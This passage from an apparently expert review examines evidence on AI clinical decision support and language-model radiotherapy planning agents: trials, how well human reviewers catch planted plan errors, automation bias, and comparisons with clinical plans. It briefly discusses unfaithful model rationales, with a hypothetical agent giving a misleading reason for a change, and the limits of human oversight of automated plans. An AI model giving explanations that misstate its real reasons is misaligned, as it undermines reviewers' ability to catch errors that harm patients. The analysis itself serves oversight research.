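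Physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits when the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68.1% when it was red. Some of the apparent false approvals may be mistakes by the raters, because two physicians who rated the same treatment agreed only a little more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The verdicts were clearly related to treatment quality, but nobody can calculate the tool's true rate of false approvals from such inconsistent ratings.

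The benefit also depended on how the clinics introduced the tool. In the first month, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, and the interval included zero. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with alerts, but stayed at about 40% in the other group, where clinicians couldn't see the alerts. The median visit was longer in the group with alerts, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

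Ratings by language models of the same kind of notes showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues point out that this could happen if clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy a language model, so the physicians' figure is the better one to use. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and employed several of the authors, so an independent trial would be especially valuable.

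### Whether patients did better

Better notes and plans do not necessarily make patients healthier. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the clinics had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They may have been more satisfied when they left with the drugs they expected.

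Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm. In each group, one patient died after the tool had raised red alerts. The patient in the group that received alerts was an infant with low oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. The tool also missed a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy and a positive test for a stomach infection. Ordinary code could catch both if the record contained the pregnancy and the test result.

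A later trial by mostly independent researchers used patient outcomes as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

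Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the controls. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

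In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts considered the clinicians' treatment plans appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in several areas, including antibiotic use for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure.

Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. The tool might therefore have shown more benefit if clinicians had followed more of its advice.

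The tool may still have helped a few people greatly. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that it led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The trial was too small to show how often this happens or to rule out rare harm, although Agweyu and colleagues found no safety problem. They cite simulations in which detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

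Few cancer centres could enrol that many patients to test an agent that recommends drugs, although a cancer trial could be smaller because serious outcomes are more common. Until such trials exist, most of the evidence will have to come from experts who rate plans without knowing who made them. Several experts should rate each plan, and the results should show how often they disagreed, because an agent's error rate means little if two specialists can't agree on what counts as an error.

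## What human reviewers catch and miss

Most papers on planning agents name a human reviewer as the final safeguard. Liu and colleagues want physicians to supervise GPT-RadPlan continuously, and Jafar and Jia leave approval of every plan to the physician. The protection this gives depends on how many errors reviewers find in a finished plan.

### Planted errors in automated plans

The most direct test is *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, by Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. They hid mistakes in plans from an automated system, the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA). A user enters the prescription, the areas to treat and the safety margins in a form, and the RPA outlines the structures and makes the plan. The RPA isn't a language-model agent, but GPT-RadPlan and the Dallas platform also start from a prescription and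 outlines supplied from outside, so the same mistakes could reach them.

The test used scans of 20 past prostate patients, half of them chosen for difficult anatomy. The written directive specified 60 Gy to the prostate, with a margin of 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in every other direction. Court and colleagues entered wrong values for five patients. Three plans had a margin of 3 mm in every direction, one had a prescription of 66 Gy, and one had both errors.

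Five physicists reviewed the plans as they normally would, with no hint of which errors to look for. They had the directive but not the form with the entered values, because Court and colleagues assumed that reviewers often lack such documents or don't read them.

The abstract reports that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, but the counts come to 7 out of 10. Four of the five physicists caught the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three of the five caught the one in the second ten. (The text mentions two wrong prescriptions in the second set, but the list of entered values shows only one.) With so few chances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Nobody flagged a correct prescription. Still, the task only required noticing that 66 differs from 60, which a computed check with access to both numbers would never miss.

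Wrong margins were much harder to catch. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged many correct plans. Their specificity, the share of correct plans they left alone, was 13%, 31% and 63%. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, the physicist with 31% specificity would catch it but would also wrongly flag about 68 of the other 99. The physicist with 63% specificity would wrongly flag about 37.

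A physicist could also catch all four errors just by flagging most plans. The physicist with the lowest specificity flagged 14 of the 16 correct plans, and flagging plans at random at that rate would catch all four errors 59% of the time. At the rate of the physicist with the highest specificity, the chance is only 2%, so that physicist could probably tell wrong margins from right ones to some extent.

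The plans with wrong margins looked good because the software had planned them well for the wrong target. A smaller margin makes a smaller target, and the RPA gave that target its full dose. The table shows the median D98 for each target.

| Target | Required D98 | In the target as drawn | In the target the directive called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
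| Pelvic nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

A reviewer who reads the dose-volume histogram (DVH) sees only the doses to the target as drawn, and those meet every goal. A language-model evaluator would get the same numbers. The plan would also pass the second dose calculation and the measurement on the treatment machine.

Court and colleagues tried two ways to make the error easier to see. One was to indicate in the target's name, in the second ten plans, whether its margin was standard, but the reviewers seemed to pay little attention to this. Two of the three who checked margins raised fewer false alarms in that set, though this could be chance because each set had only eight correct margins.

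In a third round, the physicists reviewed the first ten plans again with a reference outline drawn 5 mm outside the tumour region on every side. The outline didn't reduce the false alarms. This is weak evidence against reference outlines in general, because the correct prostate margin was 4 mm on one side and 6 mm elsewhere, so even a correct target didn't match the reference.

Margins are also hard to measure. Two of the three physicists measured them by hand on the screen, and the third recreated them in the planning software. Two programs can draw the same margin slightly differently, and Court and colleagues consider agreement to within 1 mm reasonable to expect. The planted error at the back of the prostate was only 1 mm, which is no larger than that expected difference.

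The percentages are rough, since all five physicists came from one institution and reviewed one kind of tumour. The study didn't test physicians. A quarter of the plans contained an error, far more than a clinic would expect, which may have made the reviewers more suspicious than usual. On the other hand, a clinic could show its reviewers the form, where the wrong margin would be plainly visible as a number.

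### Earlier measurements of plan review

The results fit earlier evidence, some of it from incident reports, that physics review misses many errors. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) examined three years of near misses at one institution. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,599 reports by the high-risk failures that AAPM's Task Group 275 had listed.

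Other researchers planted errors for physicists to find. *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used mock patient charts, and *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) used plans from the RPA. Each study had eight physicists.

| Study | Errors that the physicists could have caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
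| Gopan and colleagues, near misses | 125 real errors that passed through the review | 38% |
| Riegel and colleagues | 22 suboptimal plans | 32% |
| Gopan and colleagues, mock charts | 17 planted errors, each in several reviews | 67% |
| Nealon and colleagues | 5 planted errors per physicist | 68% |

Studies that plant errors probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because people who know they are in a study tend to look harder. Incident reports are also biased, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed, and staff may not bother to report those that reviewers routinely catch.

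Detection rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of error. In the mock charts, physicists noticed a planned dose that differed from the prescription in 92% of reviews, but nobody noticed a plan based on the wrong CT scan. Few reviews included that error, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39%. Riegel and colleagues found that the initial plan check caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body, but only 10 of 32 with incorrect beam settings. For a planning agent, the low detection rate for suboptimal plans is the most worrying, because an agent can easily produce a plan that is safe to deliver but worse than it should be.

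Physics review also varies between clinics. *AAPM task group report 275.S* analyses answers from 1,370 people in the US and Canada about 218 possible checks. For 111 of the checks, the reported frequency differed significantly with how openly respondents felt staff could discuss errors. An agent's developers therefore can't assume that a physicist's plan review includes the same checks at every clinic.

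Physicians miss errors too. Riegel and colleagues cite a blinded study in which weekly chart rounds, where colleagues review one another's plans, caught 55% of planted errors. Reviewers can also notice an error and still let it through. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a test in which a radiation therapist pointed out every error in a set of CT scans aloud, but got distracted and approved all the scans.

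Clinics make up for these gaps with several checks in a row. Nealon and colleagues cite research in which physics review alone caught 63% of errors and all the checks together caught 97%. According to *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist*, reaching 97% takes seven layers of checks, most of which catch fewer than half of errors on their own. This is plausible, since seven checks that each catch 40% would together catch 1 − 0.6⁷, or 97%, if they missed errors independently. A wrongly drawn target breaks that assumption, because every later check that relies on it inherits the mistake.

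An AI evaluator also changes which errors reach the human reviewer. In the earlier example of a planner that gets 90% of plans right, about 22 of every 1,000 plans the better evaluator accepts are bad. A reviewer who caught 38% of those would still approve about 14. The real number could be higher, because errors that got past the evaluator may be harder to spot than the errors in these studies.

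### How wrong advice affects clinicians

That reviewer would also see 978 good plans, which could teach them to trust the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

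The share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when they were given wrong suggestions. It fell less for very experienced radiologists, but still from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The suggestions in that experiment were simulated. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested real output from GPT-4, including its mistakes. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases. One group worked without GPT-4. The other three each received one type of output: a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each.

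| Form of advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists agreed when it was correct | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81 to 90% | 25 to 31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91 to 94% | 30% | 12.2 points |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75 to 88% | 63 to 80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |

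(The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

The ranked list did the most harm when the model was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options makes people less likely to think of a sixth. This matters for agents that offer alternative plans to help a physician weigh trade-offs. If all the plans rest on the same wrong margin, comparing them carefully would not reveal the error.

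The figures for wrong advice should be read with some caution. GPT-4 made only four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the ranked list, and the two sets of cases only partly overlapped. Some radiologists might also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a similar result, in which incorrect AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

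These studies all concern diagnosis. Someone reviewing a treatment plan can check the agent's claims against a calculated dose, which should offer some protection, but usually has no better plan for comparison.

### Whether written reasons help or persuade

Developers often present an agent's written reasoning as a way for people to supervise it. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a bare answer, but they accepted wrong diagnoses about as often. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors.

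The radiologists also don't seem to have rejected answers because of flaws in the reasoning. When the diagnosis was correct but the reasoning was wrong, they agreed with it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when both were right. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis themselves and barely read the explanation.

Part of the gain came from the model, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. However, this excluded the cases where advice could make the most difference.

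In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), biased model output greatly reduced how much physicians benefited from AI help, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A written rationale may make a good recommendation more useful, but there is little reason to expect it to help reviewers notice a bad one.

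A rationale may also be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates what drove the model's decision. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that found such explanations. Suppose an agent lowers the priority of the rectum and writes that target coverage was poor, when it had copied the new priority from an example plan. A physicist who cares about coverage would find the explanation convincing. Developers could test for this by repeating the step with a plan whose coverage is already good. If the agent makes the same change, poor coverage can't have been the whole reason.

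Written reasons are still useful after a failure, as the audit of SAGE's logs showed, but during a review a prediction is easier to check than a reason. The Dallas planning agent already predicts the effect of each change. Once the software has calculated the new dose, code could compare it with the prediction and list for the reviewer any changes that didn't have the predicted effect. A physician could learn more from that short list than from several pages of explanation.

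### Where a person can step in

A person can set the goals before planning, steer the agent between iterations, or judge the finished plan.

| When | What the person decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planning | Prescription, margins, priorities | Corrections are cheap | A wrong entry affects everything that follows |
| Between iterations | Which trade-off to try next | The agent can still change course | Needs attention again and again |
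| At the end | Whether to accept the plan | The whole dose is visible | A poor plan can look like the best available |

The best evidence is for early review. At the clinics that Riegel and colleagues studied, physicians, physicists and dosimetrists meet every day to review prescriptions and outlines before planning starts. These meetings caught 61 of 83 wrong target doses and 30 of 37 wrong preliminary prescriptions. In earlier work there, 28% of cases needed some change at this stage. The meetings deal with different errors from the later checks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But a group reviewing only a prescription and some outlines can give them its full attention, and with no finished plan to redo, it is less tempted to let something pass.

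There is much less evidence on steering. The Dallas platform shows its progress on screen and passes user feedback directly to the planning agent. In Maniscalco and colleagues' evaluation, all 60 plans ran without human input, so the results can't show whether steering improves plans or whether a person watching would have noticed a mistake. Each iteration takes about 20 minutes, so a supervisor would have to return to each plan that often or sit through more than an hour and a half of mostly waiting.

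*Human‐like AI‐based auto‐field‐in‐field whole‐brain radiotherapy treatment planning* (Jafar, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter way for a physician to steer planning. A neural network chooses the settings for a first plan, and the physician then says aloud what is wrong with it. Software transcribes the speech, and GPT-4o turns it into a structured instruction. For example, if the physician says that target coverage is poor, the program looks for settings that raise D95 or D99 by at least 5%.

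This takes little of the physician's time, but the test provided limited evidence because 14 of the 15 first plans were already acceptable. The program also searches just two settings, the priority of target coverage and the number of smaller beam segments. Neither setting applies to a specific location, so a request to reduce hot spots in one region of the brain may not get a precise response. If no combination of settings works, the program goes back to the first plan. It should notify the physician when this happens, or someone might mistake the first plan for a corrected one.

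Reviewers still need to approve the plan at the end, because they can't see the final dose until then, but that is a poor time to catch a wrong margin. Relying on the agent to escalate the problem wouldn't help either, because the agent has no reason to stop when a plan meets all its goals.

### Remedies for entry errors

Court and colleagues held a focus group with the participants in their study, which led to six proposals, in approximate order of likely effectiveness:

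1. Give each institution its own default margins, so that users seldom have to enter one.
2. Alert users when they change a default, with a reminder that margin errors are hard to catch later.
3. Provide a checklist of high-risk items for the workflow and the plan review.
4. Provide tools that verify margins automatically in the clinic's own planning system.
5. Train users to expect entry errors, and explain that margins are hard to judge by eye and differ slightly between systems.
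6. Put warnings in the user guide.

The developers are already adding the first two proposals to the RPA, but nobody has yet tested whether the proposals work for margin errors. The order generally makes sense, because a software change affects every user, including those who miss the training and the many who don't read manuals. In the study by Nealon and colleagues, only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the trainee physicists had gone through all the training material.

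A mistake in the default would affect every patient until someone noticed. An alert that appears only when a user changes the default wouldn't help a patient who needs a different margin but gets the standard one.

Some evidence suggests that checklists help reviewers catch errors. The physicists in Nealon and colleagues' study caught 27 of 40 planted errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. However, they always used the checklist in the second round, after practising on ten plans. The researchers also randomly assigned trainees to work with or without a checklist. Those without it caught 21 of 40 errors and those with it caught 21 of 30, a difference that could be due to chance. The trainees' checklist had 18 items because most of the physicists had found the original 90-item version too long.

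Automated verification should probably rank higher than fourth. A checklist can remind physicists to check the margin, but the three who did check it were poor at telling correct margins from incorrect ones. Code could measure the distance between the tumour outline and the edge of the target at hundreds of points. With a tolerance of 1.5 mm, it would ignore the normal differences between programs and still detect a 3 mm margin where the directive calls for 6 mm. Comparing the margin in the form with the one in the directive before planning starts would be even simpler.

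Plan-checking software catches only the errors its developers thought to check for. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* reports that after one clinic introduced such a program, physicists found 67% fewer errors in the reference dose, but prescription errors remained common because staff still entered prescriptions by hand. Gopan and colleagues estimated that plan-checking software could have detected only 29% of the near misses they studied at their own institution.

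People will therefore have to keep reviewing plans, and clinics can measure how well they do it. The RPA's developers intend to let users start only after they have found every error in a set of test plans. If the set contained five errors, a reviewer who normally catches 55% of errors would pass about one time in 20, but one who catches 80% would still pass only about one time in three. A test at the start can't show whether reviewers stay alert after months of good plans. To check that, a clinic could occasionally add a fictitious patient's plan with a deliberate error to the review queue, as long as the plan could never reach a treatment machine.

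## What comparisons with clinical plans prove

Most of the dose evidence for planning agents comes from studies that replan past patients' treatments and compare the new plans with the clinical ones. In these studies, the agents' plans met written dose goals about as well as the clinical plans, and sometimes better. The language model's contribution to these results is much less clear.

The newest study, *A virtual physicist framework integrating dose prediction and large language models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes from a Beijing hospital and tests a system for cervical cancer. A dose-prediction network sets each patient's starting goals, and a fairly small language model then adjusts the goals and their weights over up to 20 optimisations. Code rejects changes that break its safety rules. The run ends early only if the model outputs a stop request and code confirms that the plan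 meets every criterion. The study used 50 of its 70 patients to train the network and 10 to validate it, which left 10 for the comparison.

| System | Patients tested | Language model | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-RadPlan | 17 prostate, 13 head and neck | GPT-4V | Clinical plans, a script, Bayesian optimisation (prostate only) | Organ doses about 5 Gy lower than in the clinical plans |
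| Dallas platform | 20 brain, 20 lung, 20 prostate | GPT-5.2 | Clinical plans | 89.8% of criteria met, against 85.2% |
| SAGE | 17 prostate | Llama 3.1 | Clinical plans | Similar target coverage, mixed organ doses |
| Zero-shot agent | 20 head and neck | GPT-4.1 | Clinical plans | Most organ doses lower, brainstem maximum higher |
| Virtual physicist | 10 cervix | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Clinical plans, dose prediction alone, language model alone | Lower doses to the bladder, rectum and femoral heads |

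Two other systems add little to this comparison. According to Maniscalco and colleagues, GPT-Plan's developers tested it on 12 lung and 5 cervical patients. Zhu and colleagues credit GPT-Plan with showing that the approach is feasible. Wang and colleagues compared the trained model in their San Diego proton system only with the untrained one, so their results don't show how its plans compare with clinical ones.

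### Results against the clinical plans

Compared with the clinical plans, GPT-RadPlan reduced the mean dose from 26.5 to 21.8 Gy in the rectum and from 24.5 to 17.0 Gy in the bladder. In the head and neck, the averages in Liu and colleagues' table fall by 9 to 13 Gy for the larynx, oral cavity and parotid glands. The text gives a reduction of 4 to 6 Gy for most organs and doesn't explain the discrepancy. GPT-RadPlan's dose in the main head-and-neck target was less even, with a homogeneity index of 7.1 compared with 5.1 in the clinical plans.

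The mean doses to the brainstem and spinal cord fell by only about 1 Gy, and neither reduction was significant. For the spinal cord, the highest dose matters more than the mean, and GPT-RadPlan may have done better on that measure. The hottest 5% of the cord received at least 30.1 Gy in its plans, compared with 33.9 Gy in the clinical plans, but Liu and colleagues did not test that difference. The tests they did run could detect only lower doses, so none could have shown that GPT-RadPlan was significantly worse.

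According to the abstract, GPT-RadPlan matched or outperformed the clinical plans in all cases. It improved organ sparing in 82% of the prostate patients (14 of 17) and 75% of the head-and-neck cases, according to the results section. The 75% does not correspond to a whole number of the 13 head-and-neck patients, so it may count individual organs. Either way, a clinic should expect some patients to get no benefit.

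The Dallas platform's advantage came entirely from plans with fixed beams.

| Technique | Criteria met, clinical plans | Criteria met, platform's best plans | Patients better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed beams (IMRT) | 84.3% | 94.1% | 25 / 5 / 0 |
| Rotating arcs (VMAT) | 86.1% | 85.6% | 10 / 8 / 12 |
| All | 85.2% | 89.8% | 35 / 13 / 12 |

Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that the planning software limited how well the agents did on arcs. The software sets the shapes of the beam openings early in each optimisation and then allows only small changes, and the agents could change the objectives only before an optimisation began. If this is right, a better model would not help much with arcs unless the software also changed.

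The 89.8% is the average for the best of the five plans the platform made for each patient. The average was 84.0% after the first iteration and 86.0% after the fifth, so a clinic that used the last plan would have done about as well as its own staff. Picking the best plan is legitimate because code can score every plan without using the clinical one, but the clinic would have to add that step.

The score also treats all criteria alike, so a miss of 0.1 Gy counts the same as one of 10 Gy. For a patient with 20 criteria, a gain of 4.6 points is less than the gain from meeting one extra criterion. Some of the changes in dose were small. In the prostate patients, the share of the rectum receiving more than half the prescribed dose fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The maximum dose to the femoral heads fell by more, about 5% of the prescribed dose.

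SAGE compared least favourably with clinical plans. When it used its large model and memory, 72.0% of the rectum received at least 20 Gy, compared with 63.2% in the clinical plans. The clinical plans were significantly better than at least one version of SAGE on this measure and on both bladder measures tested. SAGE was significantly better only for the penile bulb. Nusrat and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that human planners often draw extra structures, such as rings around the target, to control how quickly the dose falls off, while SAGE could only change the priorities of a fixed list of objectives.

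Target coverage did not differ significantly between SAGE and the clinical plans. This was true even of the small model without memory, which had one plan that failed badly. The test ranks the differences between paired plans, so a plan that misses most of the target counts for no more than the largest rank. It can therefore detect a general shift in quality but is poor at detecting occasional severe failures.

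Yang and colleagues ran the zero-shot agent in the clinic's own software. It lowered the median dose to the pharynx from 47.5 to 39.9 Gy and to the larynx from 33.2 to 29.4 Gy. The highest dose in the plan fell from 76.2 to 74.5 Gy. But the maximum dose to the brainstem rose from 22.1 to 24.6 Gy, just under the 25 Gy limit listed in the paper for one of the patients.

### How fair the comparisons are

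Each of the five studies used past patients from a single institution. The cases were fairly ordinary. Zhu and colleagues excluded patients with affected lymph nodes, and Maniscalco and colleagues describe their own cases as relatively standard. The studies differ more in how well they matched the two sets of plans.

| | GPT-RadPlan | Dallas platform | SAGE | Zero-shot agent | Virtual physicist |
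|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same planning software as the clinical plans | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same beam arrangement | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Target dose equalised before comparing organs | In a second analysis | Yes | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Complexity of the beams reported | No | Monitor units only | No | No | Yes |

The use of different software is the most serious of these problems, because the optimiser may account for part of the result. GPT-RadPlan used the research program matRad, while the clinical plans came from Eclipse. Zhu and colleagues also compared clinical plans from Eclipse with automatic plans from MOZI, which calculates dose by a different method, and they warn that this may explain some of the difference. Recalculating both sets of plans with one program would remove the effect of the dose calculation, but not the effect of the optimiser.

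Using the same beam arrangement as the clinical plan makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the agent doesn't have to choose the beams. The Dallas platform copied them from each patient's clinical plan, so it started from angles that a person had already chosen for that anatomy. For new patients, who have no such plan, Maniscalco and colleagues suggest standard templates, which they have yet to test. Using the clinical beam arrangement matters less for the virtual physicist, because every patient had the same four full rotations.

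Equalising the target dose prevents an agent from sparing organs just by giving less radiation. Suppose an agent's plan has a D95 of 68 Gy in the target and a maximum of 44.5 Gy in the spinal cord, while the clinical plan has a D95 of 70 Gy. Raising the agent's plan to the same D95 multiplies every dose by 70/68. The maximum cord dose then rises to 45.8 Gy, above a 45 Gy limit that the plan had appeared to meet.

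GPT-RadPlan gave the prostate target a lower mean dose than the clinical plans did, which could by itself have lowered the dose to nearby organs. Liu and colleagues checked for this by rescaling the plans to the same mean target dose. The dose reduction shrank from 4.7 to 4.2 Gy in the rectum and from 7.5 to 7.1 Gy in the bladder, so most of it did not come from the lower target dose.

Yang and colleagues don't describe any such adjustment, and their table has no direct figure for target coverage. It gives a conformity index, which they define as the volume receiving the prescribed dose divided by the volume of the target. They count the fall in this index from 1.39 to 1.18 for the smaller target as an improvement, but underdosing part of the target also lowers the index. They say that coverage was comparable, and their example supports that, but a D95 for each patient would have shown whether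 it was.

The clinical plan is also a fairly weak benchmark. Planners given identical instructions produce plans of very different quality, and each patient here has only one clinical plan. The planners were trying to get their plans approved, not to maximise a score in a later study. Nusrat and colleagues note that once human planners have met the mandatory goals, they weigh further sparing against the time available, while SAGE continued through all ten iterations. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in the parotid glands. When a gland overlapped the target, the physician sometimes asked only for the lowest possible dose, without giving a figure, so planners prioritised other organs.

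The agents, by contrast, worked toward the same measures that were used to compare the plans. The Dallas platform gave its agents the percentage of goals each plan had met, which was also the study's score. A fairer test would give a second human planner the same criteria and a similar amount of time. Physicians could then choose between the plans without knowing who made them. None of the five studies reports either step.

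### Whether the machine can deliver the plans

A plan with excellent organ doses may be hard to deliver if it relies on many small, irregular beam openings. Nusrat and colleagues state that they did not assess this. Maniscalco and colleagues report monitor units, a measure of how much radiation the machine has to produce. The agents' plans needed 8.1% more on average, which was not a significant difference, but the standard deviation was 32.3 percentage points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one plan in six would have needed at least 40% more.

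Zhu and colleagues calculated the complexity of each of the two layers of moving metal leaves that shape their machine's beam. In the virtual physicist's plans, the layer nearer the patient did less of the shaping than in the clinical plans, and the other layer did more. The researchers consider this better balanced, but acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for judging the two layers together. None of the five studies reports measuring the agent's plans on a treatment machine, as clinics do for IMRT and VMAT plans before treatment.

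None of the studies reports repeated runs either, a limitation that Nusrat and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both list. When one SAGE plan in 17 fails to cover the target, nobody can tell whether that patient is hard to plan for or whether a second run would have covered it. A clinic could rerun the plan if the failure was bad luck, but would need a person to step in if the case is difficult.

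### How much time the agents save

The time savings look large. The Dallas platform took an average of 101 minutes per patient, while the institution's planning took 66.5 hours. SAGE's slowest version took a median of 45 minutes, compared with 2,700 minutes for the clinical plans. Yang and colleagues report that one of their plans took less than five minutes.

These studies compare the agents' computing time with clinical turnaround time. The Dallas figure includes nights and time spent on other patients. The SAGE researchers removed nights, weekends and holidays, but their 2,700 minutes still come to more than five and a half working days, which is too long for continuous work on a single prostate plan. Nusrat and colleagues acknowledge that the hands-on time is shorter, and neither study measured it. The agents' times also leave out the physician's review and any later corrections.

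Suppose a planner spends four hours working on a plan that has a turnaround of 66 hours. If an agent does that work overnight and a person needs an hour to check it, the clinic saves three hours of labour. The turnaround will fall by much more than three hours only if the plan had been waiting for a free planner, and it might hardly change if the plan had been waiting for the physician. To find out, a clinic would have to record hands-on time and turnaround for both agent-made and planner-made plans, including those that staff had to redo.

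### What the loop adds

A good result in a comparison with clinical plans doesn't show that the language model was necessary, because the optimiser, the examples or the dose prediction might account for most of the plans' quality.

In Dallas, the fixed-beam plans already scored higher than the clinical plans at all three tumour sites after the first iteration, when the agents had only the predicted doses and the stored lessons to work from. Scores for the fixed-beam plans then kept rising, but scores for the arc plans showed no such pattern.

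Choosing the best of five plans also raises the score, even if the agent learns nothing between them. If a patient's five scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best would beat their average by about 4.7 points. The actual best plans averaged 3.8 points above the fifth iteration and 5.8 above the first. Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that repeated self-correction may be a key part of the platform, but much of the difference could come from selection. Five plans made with slightly varied settings, and no agent reading the results, would be a useful comparison.

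Liu and colleagues did compare GPT-RadPlan with planning methods that use no language model. The table shows average doses for the prostate patients.

| Measure | Clinical plans | Autoplan script | Bayesian optimisation | GPT-RadPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder, mean dose | 24.5 Gy | 31.9 Gy | 23.9 Gy | 17.0 Gy |
| Rectum, mean dose | 26.5 Gy | 25.7 Gy | 22.4 Gy | 21.8 Gy |
| Rectum, D5 | 63.6 Gy | 57.6 Gy | 67.8 Gy | 58.9 Gy |

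GPT-RadPlan did clearly better for the bladder. For the rectum, Bayesian optimisation nearly matched its mean dose, and the script did slightly better in the hottest 5%. In the head and neck, the script also gave lower mean doses to the brainstem and spinal cord, by a little over 1 Gy each. Liu and colleagues do not report significance tests for these comparisons or make clear whether the script ran in the same planning software as GPT-RadPlan, which matters as much here as it does for the clinical plans. GPT-RadPlan also started with the weights from three approved plans.

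The virtual physicist provides the best evidence on the separate parts, because Zhu and colleagues made all the automatic plans for the same 10 patients in the same software. One version used only the predicted doses, with no later adjustment. Another started from a standard template, which the language model adjusted. The full system combined the two. The table gives each dose as a percentage of the prescription.

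| Measure | Prediction and language model | Prediction alone | Language model alone | Clinical plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder, mean | 65.0 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| Rectum, mean | 70.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 74.6 |
| Small bowel, mean | 40.2 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| Left femoral head, D5 | 48.2 | 74.7 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Right femoral head, D5 | 46.4 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Spinal cord, hottest 0.1 cc | 45.2 | 56.0 | 65.2 | 40.5 |

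The full system did at least slightly better than either part alone on every measure in this table. The improvement in mean bladder dose had a p-value of about 0.002 against both the clinical plans and prediction alone, the smallest value the test can give with 10 patients (2/2¹⁰). That value occurs only when all 10 patients differ in the same direction, so the improvement was very consistent. The weaker results need more caution because the researchers ran 39 tests on the doses and describe no correction for multiple testing.

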